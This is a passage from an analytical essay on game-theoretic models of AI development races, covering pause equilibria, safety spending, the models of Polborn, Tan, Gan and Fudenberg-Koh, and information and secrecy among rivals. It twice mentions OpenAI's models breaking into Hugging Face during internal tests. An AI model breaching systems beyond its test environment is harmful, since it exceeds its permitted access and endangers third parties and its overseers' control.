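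In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the wait rises to 11.3 years if people discount the future at 3% a year, then falls to 6.7 years if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good. Bostrom adds that safety research might progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, which is a reason to build the system quickly and then pause before releasing it.

Even among people now alive, the best launch date differs from person to person. An 80-year-old with cancer has more reason to want an early launch than a healthy 30-year-old, and poor people have less to lose than comfortable ones. If a developer chose the date that suited its leader, it could launch too early for young people and too late for those who are dying.

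Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Each individual faces the same danger in both cases, but Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper, in *Full speed ahead*, as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he calls abhorrent.

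### Precautions that the developer pays for alone

Jones and Bostrom ask whether and when to use AI, and waiting can both harm and benefit everyone. Spending on safety is different because the developer pays the full cost.

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $1 billion, and the head of the company owns a tenth of it, so her share of the cost is $100 million. Suppose she is also rich enough to value her own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the usual American figure. Out of pure self-interest, she would pay for the precaution only if it reduced the chance of extinction by at least one percentage point. If every life is worth $10 million, the precaution would be worthwhile for the world if it reduced that chance by one in 80 million. At $100,000 a life, a reduction of one in 800,000 would be enough.

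Even a developer who was typical in every other way would have this problem, because she would pay a tenth of the cost but receive one eight-billionth of the protection. If the company acted on behalf of a million shareholders and employees, each valuing their life at $10 million, it would buy the precaution only if doing so reduced the risk by at least one in 10,000.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes a similar problem among investors. In its model, investors take into account the money they would lose if AI went wrong, but each ignores how their own investment affects the chance of that happening.

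Jones found that selfish people would favour spending at least 1% of GDP on safety in most cases, but his calculation assumes that everyone pays. A selfish American could sensibly vote for a $1,000 tax on every American, because the total raised might noticeably improve her own chance of survival. She would have no selfish reason to donate $1,000 on her own.

### People who are not yet born

A developer that gave equal weight to every living person would still leave out future generations. In Häggström's example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Bostrom once estimated that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future, and counting them would raise the expected loss to 10 billion lives. On that estimate, people now alive are less than a millionth of everyone with something at stake.

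Häggström prefers not to rely on this argument. Philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, and he thinks the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act.

Future generations can matter a great deal even without tiny probabilities. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people now alive do best if the launch happens after about nine years, at a risk of 19%. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would wait about 38 years, until the risk had fallen to 0.9%, if other dangers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year and successful AI would remove them. The answers differ because individuals may die of ordinary causes while they wait, but those deaths don't threaten humanity's survival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 forum post by Binder, likewise concludes that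 selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

Jones found an exception. Suppose AI would bring infinite consumption and γ is 2. Giving much more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. But if AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy longer lives too. However, these figures compare using AI now with never using it. If people could develop the same AI more safely 38 years from now, nearly all later generations would still get the longer lives.

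Some philosophers think that people who are never born lose nothing. If so, extinction doesn't harm them. That view doesn't apply to Barnes's other kind of existential catastrophe, in which people survive but permanently lose any real say over their future. The head of the developer might suffer little from that loss herself, and most of the people who lived with it would be born long after she died.

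Much of the externality can therefore remain even without a race. Fear of death should stop an informed developer from taking a 50% risk of extinction unless she values success at least as much as her life, which she might if she expected success to let her live for centuries. If people now alive would share the gains, that fear can also make her decision to launch roughly right for them. But it gives her almost no reason to pay for precautions that each remove a small part of the risk, and no selfish reason to consider people who will live after her.

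## Whether fully informed rivals still race

A developer with no competitor can hold back and know that nobody else will launch. Most developers cannot be sure of that, and many people describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. If they are right, two developers would race even if both knew the exact risk and a catastrophe would kill them both. Barnett would then be wrong to doubt that informed, rational developers have any incentive to race dangerously.

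*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this description in order to reject it, arguing that people may overestimate the benefits of racing and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people.) Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, has also argued for years that an AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma.

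A simple game shows that the answer depends on how large the risk is. Two evenly matched developers can each build a powerful system or hold back. Both know P, the probability that the first such system causes a catastrophe. Winning the race is worth W, losing it costs W, and a catastrophe costs each developer D. The first system decides what happens to everyone, so a second one adds no danger. If one developer builds while the other holds back, the builder can expect

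(1 − P)·W − P·D

If both hold back, each gets zero. A developer therefore gains by breaking a joint pause only if this sum is positive, which means that P must be below

W/(W + D)

If D is nine times W, this threshold is 10%. The table shows one developer's average result, in units of W, at one risk below the threshold and one above it.

| | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
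| It builds and the other holds back | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It holds back and the other builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a 5% risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by building, whether the other holds back (0.50 against 0) or builds (−0.45 against −1.40). Both therefore build, and both do worse than if they had both held back.

At a 20% risk, neither developer would break a pause, because building alone averages −1.00. But if one expects the other to build, it will build too, since building then averages −1.80 and holding back averages −2.60. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating, and who will each chase a rabbit if they doubt the other. There are two equilibria, one where both developers pause and one where both build. In either, neither developer can do better by changing its choice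 alone.

The threshold equals G/(1 + G), the limit for a selfish developer without a rival, because G is W divided by D. But if the rival isn't holding back, a developer may join a race at a risk it would never have taken alone.

So Barnett is partly right. When the risk is above the threshold, developers will keep to a pause without the threat of punishment, as long as each trusts the other to do the same. But risks below the threshold can still be terrible. In this example, two perfectly informed developers would accept a 5% chance of human extinction, which means 400 million expected deaths among people now alive.

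### When a second system adds danger

Both developers racing is an equilibrium at a 20% risk only because the second adds no danger by joining. Suppose instead that each system has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one developer is already building, a second raises the total risk from 20% to 36%. Joining would then have an average result of −3.24, worse than the −2.60 from holding back. Each developer does best by holding back whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other.

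Suppose the first system turns out to be harmless. A developer that held back has lost W. One that joined has a chance P of losing D. If its own system is harmless too, it is equally likely to win or lose W, which averages to zero. Joining is therefore better only if P·D is less than W. If D is nine times W, holding back is always better when the risk is above about 11%. At a 5% risk, both developers would still build.

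Without this extra danger, building could be better than restraint unless catastrophe is certain, because then nobody can win.

Which version is more realistic depends on what the first system can do. If it could immediately stop every later system, or had already killed everyone, a second one would make no difference. If several developers finish within months of each other and all run their own systems, each system is a separate source of danger. Smaller incidents look more like the second case. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without help from any other developer's models, and a second developer with equally weak test environments would have created another chance of a breach.

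### Small reductions in safety

Developers can usually decide how careful to be as well as whether to build, and a small reduction in safety may give them a small lead.

Much of the later work on this stems from Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each team in their model has a level of capability, and taking precautions slows the team down. All teams also share the same level of enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success compared with a disaster. At zero enmity, a team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

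Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by Δ, and that its system has a probability s of being safe. If enmity is e, the runner-up values letting the leader win at s·(1 − e). To overtake, it would have to make its own system less safe than the leader's by Δ, which would give it s − Δ. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of only

s = Δ/e

before the runner-up would rather cut corners and win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's system has a 40% chance of being safe. If the teams are level, they cut safety to nothing. This happens although both teams are fully informed about each other.

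Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studied rivals who fear catastrophe much more than they want to win. Each rival decides how loosely to restrain its technology, for example by choosing how much an AI system may do without human approval. Looser restraint makes the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but some unknown level of looseness triggers a catastrophe for everyone.

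Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe and gains π by winning, where π can be much less than 1. The parameter α measures how sensitive the contest is to differences in strength. In a contest between two players, the one whose technology is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30.

In Polborn's model, the chance of catastrophe depends only on how reckless the most reckless player is. A player that is more careful than that rival loses some of its chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it relaxes until it matches the rival. If everyone else is fully reckless, one player's caution doesn't reduce the risk, so full recklessness is always an equilibrium.

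There may be safer equilibria too, and players who can coordinate have good reason to choose the safest. If catastrophe becomes more likely in proportion to looseness, the risk in the safest equilibrium with N players is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1))·(1 + π/N)/(α·π)]

as long as this is less than the risk with no restraint at all. With two players and a prize of 0.1, the risk is about 7% when α is 3 and about 42% when α is 30.

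Polborn's informed players would accept a 42% chance of disaster for a prize worth a tenth of what they could lose. With the same values, neither player in the all-or-nothing game would break a pause if the risk were above 9%. The results differ because breaking a pause means taking the whole risk at once, while Polborn's players can add to it slightly.

Suppose α is 30 and both players have accepted a 10% risk. If one loosens its restraint by 1%, the risk rises to 10.1%, which costs it about 0.001. Its chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe, rises from 50% to about 57.5%, which is worth nearly 0.007. Its rival has the same incentive, and once both have loosened, neither has an advantage and the extra risk remains. At 42%, a further 1% of looseness adds 0.42 percentage points of risk, and the gain no longer covers the cost. (Polborn's players choose simultaneously, but the same comparison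 rules out a safer equilibrium.)

On average, each player ends up with −0.39, whereas stopping at a level with no risk would have given each of them 0.05. Even when α is 3, the average result is −0.02, so both would still have been better off with complete safety.

The player who most wants to win determines the level of risk for everyone. If both players value winning at only 0.01, the safest equilibrium has a 7% risk even with α at 30. If one of them values it at 0.1, the risk is 42%, and the more cautious player accepts all of it. Polborn's example is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. Against a less cautious rival, his restraint would have reduced the danger only if the rival had copied it.

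A decisive enough contest can also rule out every equilibrium safer than abandoning all restraint. If abandoning all restraint carried a 40% risk, two players with a prize of 0.1 and an α of 30 would do so, because the lowest risk at which they would stop is 42%.

How much this matters for AI depends on how decisive a small advantage is. An α of 30 is extreme for ordinary business, where customers can use several developers' models and switch between them. It is more plausible if a slightly better system could quickly improve itself and leave every competitor behind. But Polborn's argument doesn't require such an extreme value, because a much lower α still produces a 7% risk of human extinction, which most people would find intolerable.

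### When the rival will launch anyway

Tan reached an even bleaker conclusion by studying the last stage of a race, when two rivals are deciding whether to launch. Suppose launching costs I and the winner takes everything. In the notation of the two-player game, except that losing costs nothing beyond the missed prize, the side that launches first expects

(1 − P)·W − P·D − I

while the side that waits expects −P·D, because it suffers the catastrophe as well. Launching first is better if (1 − P)·W is more than I. The size of the catastrophe has dropped out of the comparison.

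For example, suppose the risk is 20%, launching costs $40 billion and the prize is $100 billion. If a catastrophe would cost each side $1 trillion, the side that launches loses $160 billion on average, and the side that waits loses $200 billion. If a catastrophe would cost each side $10 trillion, they lose an average of $1.96 trillion and $2 trillion respectively. Launching is $40 billion better in both cases, although each side would be far better off if neither launched.

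Tan uses the term "suicide region" for prizes that are large enough to make launching better than waiting, but too small to justify the risk. In this example, launching beats waiting for any prize above $50 billion, but its expected value is positive only above $300 billion if a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, or above $2.55 trillion if it would cost $10 trillion. A worse catastrophe therefore enlarges the region without deterring anyone. Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

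The result depends on the strong assumption that if the first side waits, the rival will launch at the same risk. Tan, who mainly had the United States and China in mind, treats the rival's acceleration as the default. This is like considering only the cases in the two-player game where the other developer builds. If a second system adds no danger, building was the best response in those cases at both 5% and 20% risk.

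Tan's result is therefore compatible with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modelled the race for RAND, an American research organisation, and considered the choice before either side had committed itself. As Tan describes their finding, once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a game where cooperation can last. The prospect of a large enough catastrophe can keep two rivals from starting a race, but it may not stop either of them once each is sure that the other will finish.

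Even a slight change to the assumption makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. Suppose that if one side waited, the other would spend a little longer on safety and launch at a risk of 18% instead of 20%. With a $10 trillion catastrophe, a developer would lose $1.8 trillion on average by waiting and $1.96 trillion by launching. In this example, the two-point reduction in risk makes waiting better whenever a catastrophe would cost more than $2 trillion. A developer might reasonably expect such a reduction if its rival was hurrying only because it feared losing.

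Tan's argument also depends on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the runner-up kept 40% of the prize, launching first would be worthwhile only for prizes above $250 billion, compared with $50 billion when the runner-up gets nothing. Companies selling to the same customers may well share the market, so the argument is more convincing for a contest over military dominance than for commercial competition.

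Developers may also disagree about whose system is safer. Suppose a developer believes that its own system has a 20% risk of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and that its rival's has a 25% risk. It then expects an extra $50 billion of benefit from launching first, which is more than the $40 billion cost, so it would launch even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium" and points out that it grows with the size of the catastrophe.

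Full information would help here. If both developers think their own system is safer, at least one of them is wrong. Once the developer with the 25% risk knew the truth, it would have a $50 billion incentive to let the other launch first. Barnett's diagnosis fits this case well, because rivals who each believe they are protecting the world can race out of ignorance.

### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

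A similar trap can appear before rivals are close to launching. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed makes a developer more likely to reach AGI first, but leaves less for safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely.

In their model, reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for a developer only while the number of developers is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk of catastrophe makes the expected payoff negative, but the developers race anyway. Dziuda explained in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt developers whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

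A hypothetical example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a catastrophe is four times as bad for a developer as winning is good. Reaching AGI is worthwhile on average only if the risk is below 20%. Suppose also that the risk is 10% with two developers and 30% with five. Each of the five would reject AGI at a 30% risk if it were alone, because it would lose half the value of winning on average.

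But each developer also knows that the other four will keep racing. If it stays in the race, it has a one-in-five chance of winning and an average result of −1.06. If it leaves and the risk remains 30%, its average result is −1.20. It therefore stays, although it would prefer that nobody raced.

Leaving would be the better choice if it lowered the risk below 26.5%, for instance because the other four could then spend more on safety. So either racing or leaving can be in an informed developer's self-interest, depending on how much its own participation affects the danger.

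Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving every developer more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. The effect on the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on the number of competitors. Below the critical number, extra resources reduce the risk because developers can spend more on safety as well as speed, but above it they increase the risk.

### Whether more competitors make the race worse

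Adding developers raises the risk in the model Polborn built with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. But in Polborn's own model, two competitors are the worst case, and adding more makes the safest equilibrium safer, provided that nobody values winning more than avoiding catastrophe.

In Polborn's model, adding players can reduce risk because a small advantage then raises a player's chance of winning by less. When α is 30, loosening restraint by 1% raises that chance by about 7.5 percentage points with two players but only 2.7 points with ten. The player's own death is just as bad however many rivals also die. With a prize of 0.1, the risk in the safest equilibrium falls from 42% with two players to 39% with three and 21% with ten.

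That calculation assumes that newcomers are no keener to win than the existing players. This is doubtful, because more competitors mean more chances that one of them is unusually reckless, and one very keen newcomer would set the level of risk for everyone. Suppose α is 3 and two players value winning at 0.1, so the risk is 7%. If a third player joins who values winning at 0.2, the risk rises to 11%.

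Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how much depends on where the danger comes from. In his model, each developer does its own research on its own computers, and a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all of them have at stake. He first assumes that, at a given research effort, the industry's total danger stays the same however many developers there are. As more join, each contributes a smaller part of that danger, so it takes less of the harm from speeding up into account. It also has more rivals to take business from. Developers therefore race harder, and in his illustrative calculation the risk of catastrophe rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three.

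He then held the danger from each developer fixed instead, so every newcomer added to the total. Developers sometimes put less effort into capability research as their number grew, because an extra rival reduced the value of a head start. But the total risk still rose in every case he calculated, from one developer to five. Adding a developer can raise the total risk even if every developer becomes more careful. If two developers each have an independent 6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 12%. If a third joins and each developer's risk falls to 5%, the total is about 14%.

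| Model | Where the danger comes from | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Polborn | The least careful developer | Lower risk, unless a newcomer is keener to win |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources going to speed instead of safety | Higher risk |
| Gan, total danger fixed | Every developer, each adding a smaller part | Harder racing and higher risk |
| Gan, danger per developer fixed | Every developer, each adding the same amount | Sometimes slower research, but higher total risk |

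When developers build and run separate systems, it seems more realistic to assume that each adds some danger than that only the least careful one matters. More competitors would then probably make a catastrophe more likely. Polborn's result is still a good reason not to expect too much from mergers, because two closely matched developers can be enough for a very dangerous race.

### When rivals can respond to each other

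In most of these models, developers choose only once. Real developers can slow down, see what a competitor does and speed up again, so each can respond if a rival breaks a pause.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of disaster. The hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens given that it has not happened yet, stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

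The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves, holding development back so that safety research can keep up. When they are level and not too far ahead of safety research, pacing means that both pause until the research catches up and then advance with it. If one company is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader advances only to its preferred distance ahead of safety research and then waits. The follower's progress adds no danger until it passes the leader, because only the more advanced system creates the hazard.

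Fudenberg and Koh found that when the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but permanent joint pacing is not. At intermediate levels, the companies could settle into either. When the hazard is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at full speed no longer is. As in the two-player game, greater danger can make mutual restraint sustainable.

Suppose that racing would increase each company's profits by 4% a year, and that safety research advances at half the companies' maximum speed. Keeping pace with safety research would then reduce profit growth to 2% a year but remove the hazard. If the hazard from racing were constant and above 2% a year, both companies would gain from pacing together. For the joint slowdown to hold, each company must also expect to lose more than it gains if it sprints ahead and its rival responds.

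Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the companies give up less by waiting for it. However, when the hazard rises linearly with the gap, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can, so two companies could still race because each expected the other to.

The companies in this model lose only their profits in a disaster. If they also counted harm to other people, pacing would be easier to sustain. But the results depend on each company seeing its rival's progress, and hidden progress makes a pause harder to maintain. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that, in an earlier model where stopping is permanent, rivals who see each other stop take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a definite limit.

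### When Barnett's claim holds

These models differ less than they seem to. In each, a self-interested developer weighs the extra danger its own decision creates against what it would gain by going ahead. A catastrophe would harm the developer too, but that restrains it only to the extent that its own decision makes the catastrophe more likely.

In the two-player game, a developer that breaks a pause creates the whole danger, so it holds back when the risk is above W/(W + D). In Polborn's model, the developer adds only a little to a danger that already exists, and in Tan's it adds nothing because the rival would launch anyway. So even a developer that greatly fears a catastrophe can gain by racing.

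Barnett's claim holds without trust between the two developers if the risk is above W/(W + D) and each system adds enough danger of its own. In the game where the systems' risks are independent, P·D must also be greater than W. An informed developer would then hold back even if its rival was building.

If a second system adds no danger, the claim holds only if the risk is above the threshold of every developer able to build and each expects the others to hold back. Suppose the known risk is 10%, and a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as winning is good for most developers, but only four times as bad for one. Most developers then have a threshold of 1%, but the one with a threshold of 20% would break the pause. The others would then have a reason to join the race, although none of them would have started it.

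For a pause to be useful, developers must also gain little from being slightly less careful than their rivals. Otherwise they may formally keep the pause but weaken the precautions that made it useful, as the players in Polborn's model do. They have a better chance of preventing this if they can observe each other and respond quickly.

The claim fails when the known risk is below W/(W + D), when a rival will launch regardless and another system adds little danger, or when a small lead is decisive. Knowing more about the risk wouldn't necessarily help in these cases, and it could even start a race. Suppose two developers with a threshold of 10% are holding back because they think the risk is 20%. If they learned that it was 5%, each would gain by building, regardless of what the other did. If they had instead thought the risk was 5% and learned that it was 20%, a pause would become possible,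 but each would still have to believe that the other would stop.

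## What developers would have to know about the risk and about each other

Barnett's claim applies to developers who know all the relevant facts. In a race, those facts include how dangerous AI is, how far rivals have got, whether they have stopped, and whether they are rational enough to stop. Knowing that a rival has stopped usually makes a race safer, but knowing how far it has got can make it more dangerous.

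### When well-informed rivals stop

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, first considers two companies that both know how the hazard rate rises as the technology advances. Each sees at once if the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational. The model assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so once both companies have stopped for good, they can safely keep selling what they have built. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits.

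Suppose one company has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue for another month. Another month's progress would raise its profits by some percentage from then on, but might also cause a disaster that destroyed all of them. It should stop once

hazard rate ≥ proportional gain in profit from going further

For example, if a month's progress would raise a monopolist's profits by 1%, the monopolist stops when the hazard reaches 1% a month. A company with an equally advanced rival can gain more, because it also takes customers from that rival. If it would gain 5% a month, it has a reason to continue until the hazard reaches 5% a month.

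This can greatly increase the total risk. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a month and doubles every six months, the monopolist stops at about 20 months, after taking a 7.5% total risk of disaster. The two rivals could continue for about 34 months and take a 35% risk.

While both rivals are racing, each gains only 1% a month rather than 5%, because the other four percentage points come from taking customers from a rival that stands still. Both would therefore be better off if they stopped together when the hazard reached 1%. But if only one stopped at that point, the other would carry on and take its customers.

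Perfect observation limits the race because either company can end it by stopping once the hazard reaches 5%. Its rival sees this immediately and stops too, because the 5% a month it could gain by continuing alone no longer compensates for the hazard. Continuing past this point would be a mistake even for a company whose rival stood still, and a worse one if the rival also continued.

The limit depends on what the companies stand to lose, which in this model is only their profits. If the head of a company valued her own life as much as all its remaining profits, she would lose twice as much in a disaster, and she would stop when the hazard reached 2.5% a month. In the example, she would stop six months earlier, after a total risk of 19%. She would still take far more risk than the monopolist that cares only about money.

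Fudenberg and Koh also sketched what happens if the danger continues after development stops, for instance because the existing systems could still cause a disaster. A company then stops only when its proportional gain is no more than

(rise in the hazard from going further) / (discount rate + current hazard)

Suppose the company discounts future profits at 2% a month and would gain 5% from another month's progress. If it already faces a hazard of 1% a month, it stops when another month's progress would add at least 0.15 percentage points to that hazard. If the existing hazard is 10%, the threshold rises to 0.6 points, because the company doesn't expect to survive long enough to earn much. Learning that existing systems are very dangerous could therefore make a company that cares only about profit less cautious about building the next one.

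### Noticing that a rival has stopped

Stopping is less attractive if the rival takes a long time to notice. Until then, the company that stopped loses customers and still faces the danger from its rival's work. In the version of the model with slow detection, the rival learns of a stop after a random delay.

Suppose the hazard is 10% a month, well above the 5% at which informed rivals would stop. A company's own progress raises its profits by 5% a month, its rival's progress lowers them by 4%, and the company discounts future profits at 2% a month. The table shows what different outcomes are worth to the company if news takes an average of a year to arrive.

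| Outcome | Value in months of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both companies stop now | 50.0 |
| Its rival stops now, and it stops when it hears | 33.7 |
| It stops now, and its rival stops when it hears | 21.2 |
| Both race until disaster | 9.1 |
| It stops now, and its rival never does | 6.3 |

Stopping first is worth more than racing until disaster, so two rational companies won't race forever. But if news took more than 90 months to arrive on average, neither company would gain by stopping first, and both could race until a disaster happened, even though they knew the hazard exactly. Fudenberg and Koh found that even with faster news, the companies may overshoot the limit for a while, because each would rather stop second. Under fairly general conditions, the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the average delay does.

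A delay of 90 months is very long, so at such a high hazard, slow news alone seems unlikely to trap two companies that trust each other. Companies that don't trust each other need much faster news.

### Doubting that a rival would ever stop

Suppose each company thinks its rival may be irrational and keep racing whatever it learns. Stopping first is then worth 21.2 months of profit if the rival is rational and 6.3 if it isn't. Racing until disaster is worth 9.1, so a company should stop first only if it thinks there is at least a 19% chance that its rival is rational.

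The companies could instead stop on an agreed date. This takes slightly less trust, because a rational rival would stop on that date rather than wait for news that the other had stopped. But each company is tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. Waiting protects it from an irrational rival, but if the rival is rational, the company keeps racing for months after the rival has stopped. In the example, stopping on the agreed date is better than waiting if the rival is at least 15% likely to be rational.

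If each company gives the other less than a 15% chance of being rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both are in fact rational. Between 15% and 19%, they might stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 19%, two rational companies become increasingly unlikely to race forever. At 50%, the probability that they do is at most about 5%.

These thresholds are low because racing is almost worthless at a hazard of 10% a month. At 6% a month, with the same delay, a company would stop first only if it thought its rival was at least 35% likely to be rational. So companies need more trust when the danger is smaller, even though that danger may still be enormous by ordinary standards.

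Faster news doesn't always help companies that distrust each other. Suppose each gives its rival a 14% chance of being rational. If news takes two years to arrive on average, they can stop on an agreed date. If it takes one year, they can't, because confirmation comes soon enough that both would rather wait for it. If it takes six months, a company can stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

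### Models that rivals cannot see

The limit in *Racing to Ruin* depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let companies slow down and speed up again.

In the earlier example of this model, racing together raised each company's profits by 4% a year, and safety research advanced at half the companies' top speed. Suppose the 4% combines a 10% gain from a company's own progress with a 6% loss from its rival's. The outcomes below assume that the hazard from getting ahead of safety research is constant.

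| Hazard while ahead of safety research | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing only |
| 2% to 5% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing, but not a permanent race |

The 2% boundary is the profit growth that both companies give up by pacing together. The 5% boundary is what a company gives up by slowing to half speed while its rival races, which is half of the 10% it gains from its own progress. Above 5%, a company in the lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did, because only the most advanced system creates the hazard.

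These results assume that each company sees its rival's progress immediately. But developers can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore considered what happens if rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it. A company can then pretend to keep pace while secretly racing, and it has a lasting lead by the time its rival finds out.

The companies can tolerate a longer lag when the hazard is higher, so secrecy matters most when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. In the example, if they discount profits at 10% a year and the hazard is 2.2% a year, pacing can last only if models stay hidden for no more than about ten months. At 2.5%, the limit is a little over two years. Above 5%, pacing can last however long the lag is, and below 2% it can't last even with a short one.

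The calculation assumes that a hidden model is harmless until its developer deploys it. The breach of Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests, makes that hard to accept. If hidden models are dangerous, a company that races in secret takes on more risk itself, but its rivals and the public face a danger they can't see. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside developers could shorten the lag by tracking internal progress.

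### When knowing a rival's strength increases the risk

A developer that reveals its progress also shows its rivals how close they are to winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early version of the race model described earlier, compares three cases: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. The model assumes that each team knows exactly how much danger it creates by neglecting safety.

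In the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. As before, enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success. These are the risks of disaster with two teams.

| What teams know | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
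|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

Risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because each then has an even chance of winning and can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. When every team knows all the capabilities, teams cut corners if they are nearly level, as in the earlier example. This makes full knowledge more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability when enmity is high and capabilities range widely, but full knowledge is safer with the lower enmity and narrower range in the table.

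In that model, the higher score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager allowed for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their version, a parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. In their main numerical example, where enmity is 0.9, full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6.

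Luck reduces what close rivals gain by cutting corners, so rivals who know they are close become safer quickly as luck becomes more important. When capabilities are secret, a weak team still takes large risks, and luck sometimes lets it win. Even when luck plays no part, letting teams know each other's capabilities may add little risk. With the settings from the main example, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether teams know everyone's capability or only their own.

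Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a lead to be more decisive when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because developers then know how effort turns into progress. If so, information about rivals would be most dangerous when several nearly level developers were scaling up the same proven method, and less dangerous when the next advance depended on an idea nobody had found yet.

They also give historical examples of how secrecy and publicity affect races. Secrecy worsened the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build long-range missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. But South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon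 in 1979 and five more by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race. Publicity did spur a rival in October 1957, when the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed the United States that it was narrowly behind. The United States launched its own satellite within four months.

These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose each one to fit a particular combination of secrecy and distance between rivals. The missile race also doesn't fit perfectly. The United States discovered its mistake in 1961 but had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance of Soviet strength can't explain most of the build-up.

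The case for secrecy conflicts less with Fudenberg and Koh's results than it seems to. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the other does, so it can use information about a rival only to judge whether cutting corners might win. If developers can respond, they can also use that information to punish a rival that breaks a pause, which gives the rival a reason to keep to it. If they couldn't see or respond to a rival's change of speed, publishing how advanced each developer is would risk encouraging them to cut corners without deterring them from breaking a pause.

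### When developers disagree about the risk

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone agrees on how dangerous the technology is. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, considered people who all care only about the common good but disagree about whether an action would serve it. Any one of them could take the action alone. If each follows their own judgment, somebody will act more often than is best for everyone, because it takes only one person who is too optimistic.

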